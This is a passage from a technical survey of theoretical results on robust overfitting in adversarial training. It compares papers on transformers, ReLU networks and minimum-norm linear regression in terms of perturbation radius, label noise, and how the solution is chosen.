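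The same trends appeared on MNIST, whose images don't satisfy the assumptions. The theorem covers problems with far more dimensions than examples, such as medical data from a few patients. CIFAR-10 has only 3,072 dimensions, while $n^2\log n$ is about 27 billion, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Wang and colleagues see no conflict between their result and robust overfitting on images, because their result assumes a special data model and a limited radius. They point to experiments, including those of Dong and colleagues, in which small radii prevented robust overfitting.

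Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, study a simplified transformer, a network that uses attention weights to decide how much each image patch counts. One patch carries a signal of length $s$ and the others carry noise. They distinguish three ranges of the radius:

- Up to about $s$ divided by the logarithm of the attention layer's width, training proceeds much as it would without an attack, and the network learns to attend to the signal.
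- At larger radii, up to a constant fraction of $s$, the attack cancels the learning of attention. The weights stay nearly uniform and the transformer acts like a linear model. It can still become robust, but it needs a stronger signal or more data, and training takes longer by a factor equal to the number of patches.
- From $s$ upwards, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

The upper end of the middle range must lie below $0.71s$. The two classes have orthogonal signals, so each signal is $0.71s$ from their midpoint, and an attacker with that radius can make the classes identical.

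In simulations with 2 to 22 training examples and a radius of $0.05s$, robust test accuracy was high when the number of examples times the squared signal-to-noise ratio exceeded a constant, as the theorem predicts. Zhang and colleagues found similar boundaries between high and low robust accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet after adding artificial noise to the images. But their data model contains no wrong labels, so a perfect classifier exists and the second condition for benign overfitting is not met. The theorem shows that memorizing noise in the inputs can be harmless, which is a weaker claim than benign overfitting.

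### Robust networks that fit every training ball

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, don't follow training at all. They ask whether a ReLU network with zero adversarial training loss *can* be robust, for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and a much wider range of data. They assume:

- *Separation.* Inputs whose more likely label is $+1$ lie at least $2\delta$ from those whose more likely label is $-1$.
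- *Data quality.* The label probability $\eta(x)$ differs from one half by more than some $\zeta>0$ at every input. If 10% of labels are flipped, $\zeta$ can be anything below 0.4.
- *Smoothness.* The function $\eta$ has $\alpha$ bounded derivatives.
- *Density.* The density of the inputs lies between two positive constants.
- *Small radius.* Any two training inputs are more than $6\delta$ apart, whatever their labels.

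Their network has the same form as Li and Li's classifier $f_S$. It gives the recorded label, right or wrong, throughout each training ball and follows a general rule $\hat f$ almost everywhere else. This rule approximates $2\eta-1$ closely enough to predict the more likely label at every possible input. Each width of the ramp at the edge of the balls gives a different network, so there are infinitely many such networks.

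A wrong memorized label affects clean predictions in a cube of side $2\delta$. Under attack it affects a cube of side $4\delta$, because an attacker can move any input within $\delta$ of the memorized ball into it. So the excess clean error is at most of order $n(2\delta)^d$, apart from a slight increase for the ramp, while the excess robust error is of order $n(4\delta)^d$. Shi and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $n(4\delta)^d$ for every network of this size that minimizes the adversarial training loss, and conclude that "a robust generalization gap is inevitable".

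This is a gap between robust and clean test error, and it is extremely small. For CIFAR-10 at the usual radius, $n(4\delta)^d$ is about $10^{-2764}$. Images are not spread evenly over the cube, so the hidden constants may be large, but the bound is no reason to expect a gap of 38 points. Without label noise, the lower bound is zero.

The condition on the radius is stricter than class separation. Shi and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 satisfies it because $n^{-1/d}$ is almost 1, but this number is only an upper limit on half the distance between the closest inputs. When Yang and colleagues measured distances with random labels, the closest training pair was 0.125 apart, which is less than $6\delta = 0.188$.

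### How many parameters such a network needs

The construction takes on the order of

$$\zeta^{-d/\alpha}\log\frac1\zeta+n$$

parameters. The first term is for the general rule and the second for memorization. If the first term is no larger than the second, order $n$ parameters suffice, which Shi and colleagues call linear over-parameterization. For CIFAR-10 with $\zeta=0.4$, this would take about 260 bounded derivatives. With only one, the first term is about $10^{1222}$. The count also treats the dimension as a constant. Memorizing one ball takes $4d$ units, so the memorizing part really has order $nd$ parameters, like the network of Li and colleagues.

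The exponential lower bound of Li and colleagues holds for the hardest separated distribution, whose labels may change arbitrarily between neighbouring grid points. The smoothness assumption rules out such arbitrary changes. Approximating a function whose derivatives are at most $K$ takes about $(K/\zeta)^{d/\alpha}$ parameters. If the more likely label alternates between points $2\rho$ apart, the derivative of order $\alpha$ must reach at least about $\zeta\rho^{-\alpha}$. Substituting this for $K$ gives $\rho^{-d}$ parameters, which is again exponential. The two theorems are therefore consistent, and the network can be small only if the labels vary slowly across the input space.

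Shi and colleagues also define the attack more narrowly. Their attacker may move an input only to points where data can occur, so it can never enter the gap between the classes. In the grid example of Li and colleagues, the attacker wins by moving inputs into that gap. An attacker who changes pixels freely can also move inputs there.

Shi and colleagues prove that robust minima of the adversarial training loss exist, but leave open whether training finds them. Their construction relies on knowing $\eta$, which a learner has to estimate. Li and Li's $f_S$, built with a vulnerable clean classifier in place of $\hat f$, also has zero robust training error, so the training objective can't distinguish it from the robust construction.

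### A minimum-norm fit that is accurate and fragile

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, reach the opposite conclusion for linear regression with more parameters than examples. Many weight vectors then fit the training data exactly, and Hao and Zhang study the shortest, the minimum-norm fit. They assume the true function is linear with weights of bounded length, so an attack barely changes its output. They also assume the inputs have a few directions of high variance and a long tail of directions with low variance, the standard setting for benign overfitting. As $n$ grows, the clean excess error goes to zero, but the error under an $\ell_2$ attack of any fixed radius grows without limit.

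The cause is label noise. Let $\sigma^2$ be its variance and let $\tau$ be the total variance of the tail directions. The fit absorbs each example's label noise by using that example's tail, which has squared length $\tau$ and is nearly orthogonal to the others. For all $n$ examples, this adds about

$$\frac{n\sigma^2}{\tau}$$

to the squared length of the weights. The tail directions hardly affect the prediction for a typical new input, but an attacker can move the input along exactly the combination of them that the weights use. The theorem requires $\sigma^2$ to be much larger than $\tau/n$, which makes the added length grow without limit. Without label noise, the minimum-norm fit is a projection of the true weights and so cannot be longer than they are.

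To see the size of the effect, suppose the label depends on one input direction with variance 1 and true weight 1, and the input has a million other directions with variance one millionth each, so $\tau=1$. We use $n=1{,}000$, $\sigma^2=1$ and $\delta=0.1$. The fit in the second column includes a moderate ridge penalty, so it is no longer exact.

| | Minimum-norm fit | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
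| Clean excess squared error | 0.002 | 0.009 |
| Squared length of the weights | about 1,000 | 0.92 |
| Squared error under attack, relative to the true function | about 10 | 0.03 |

Hao and Zhang prove that, under further conditions on the data, no ridge penalty keeps the error under attack bounded while the clean error shrinks as fast as that of the minimum-norm fit. Both errors can still be small, as in the example, because the result limits only how fast the clean error can shrink while the error under attack stays bounded. They also extend the first result to wide two-layer networks whose weights stay so close to their initial values that the model is linear in the weights.

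None of these procedures uses attacked examples. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, work out when adversarial training would choose the same weights. For a linear model, the adversarial training loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\big(|y_i-\theta\cdot x_i|+\delta\|\theta\|\big)^2.$$

They prove that the minimum-norm fit minimizes this loss if and only if the radius is below a threshold that can be computed from the training data. In the example, the threshold is about 0.01. At radius 0.1, the minimum-norm fit has an adversarial training loss of about 10, whereas setting all weights to zero, which predicts 0 for every input, gives a loss of 2. Adversarial training at that radius would therefore not produce the fragile minimum-norm fit.

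The same comparison with zero weights gives a general bound. An exact fit has loss $\delta^2\|\theta\|^2$, and zero weights have a loss equal to the average squared label. If adversarial training selects the minimum-norm fit, then $\delta\|\theta\|$, the most an attack of the training radius can shift its predictions, is at most the root-mean-square label. The unlimited growth that Hao and Zhang prove can therefore occur only for a fit trained without attacks or with weaker attacks than it later faces.

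### From no lasting gap to a large gap

The favourable and unfavourable results differ in several assumptions at once. The table also includes Li and Li's patch model.

| | Radius | Label noise | How the solution is chosen | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | small fraction of the signal | low rate of wrong labels | adversarial training | near the noise rate |
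| Zhang and colleagues | up to a constant fraction of the signal | none | adversarial training | near zero |
| Li and Li, patch model | almost the whole signal | none | training on clean and attacked examples | about one half |
| Shi and colleagues | below a sixth of the distance between training inputs | allowed | built by hand | near the lowest possible |
| Hao and Zhang | any fixed radius | essential | minimum-norm fit without attacks | unbounded squared error |

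Increasing the perturbation radius relative to the signal strength can create the robust generalization gap by itself. In the example with 100 training points, raising this ratio from 0.1 to 0.5 increased robust test error from 10% to 58%, although a classifier that knew the signal would still have had an error of 10%. The critical ratio in this example is about $s\sqrt{n/d}$, so it depends on the number of training points as well as the signal strength. The gap reflects the same shortage of data that Schmidt and colleagues found in their model.

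Label noise is neither necessary nor sufficient for a large gap. The patch model has a large gap without label noise, while Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues allow some wrong labels and still get the best possible error. The damage from memorizing noisy labels depends on how much noise each *input* contains. Memorizing $n$ of them takes weights of length about $\sigma\sqrt{n/\tau}$, which is about 32 in the regression example, where $\tau=1$ and $n=1{,}000$. In the classification example, each input's noise has squared length 20,000, and memorizing 100 labels takes weights of length less than 0.1. If the label noise in the regression example had a variance of 0.0001 instead of 1, memorizing it would add only 0.001 to the squared error under attack.

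A smooth target keeps the required network small, but it doesn't determine whether training finds a robust one. In Hao and Zhang's setting, the true function is linear, and so very smooth, but the fitted model is still not robust.

Even with the same data and radius, some solutions can be more robust than others. In the regression example, a ridge penalty reduces the error under attack by a factor of about 300. For a deep network on CIFAR-10, which has many more examples than dimensions, none of these theorems identifies the solution that adversarial training selects.
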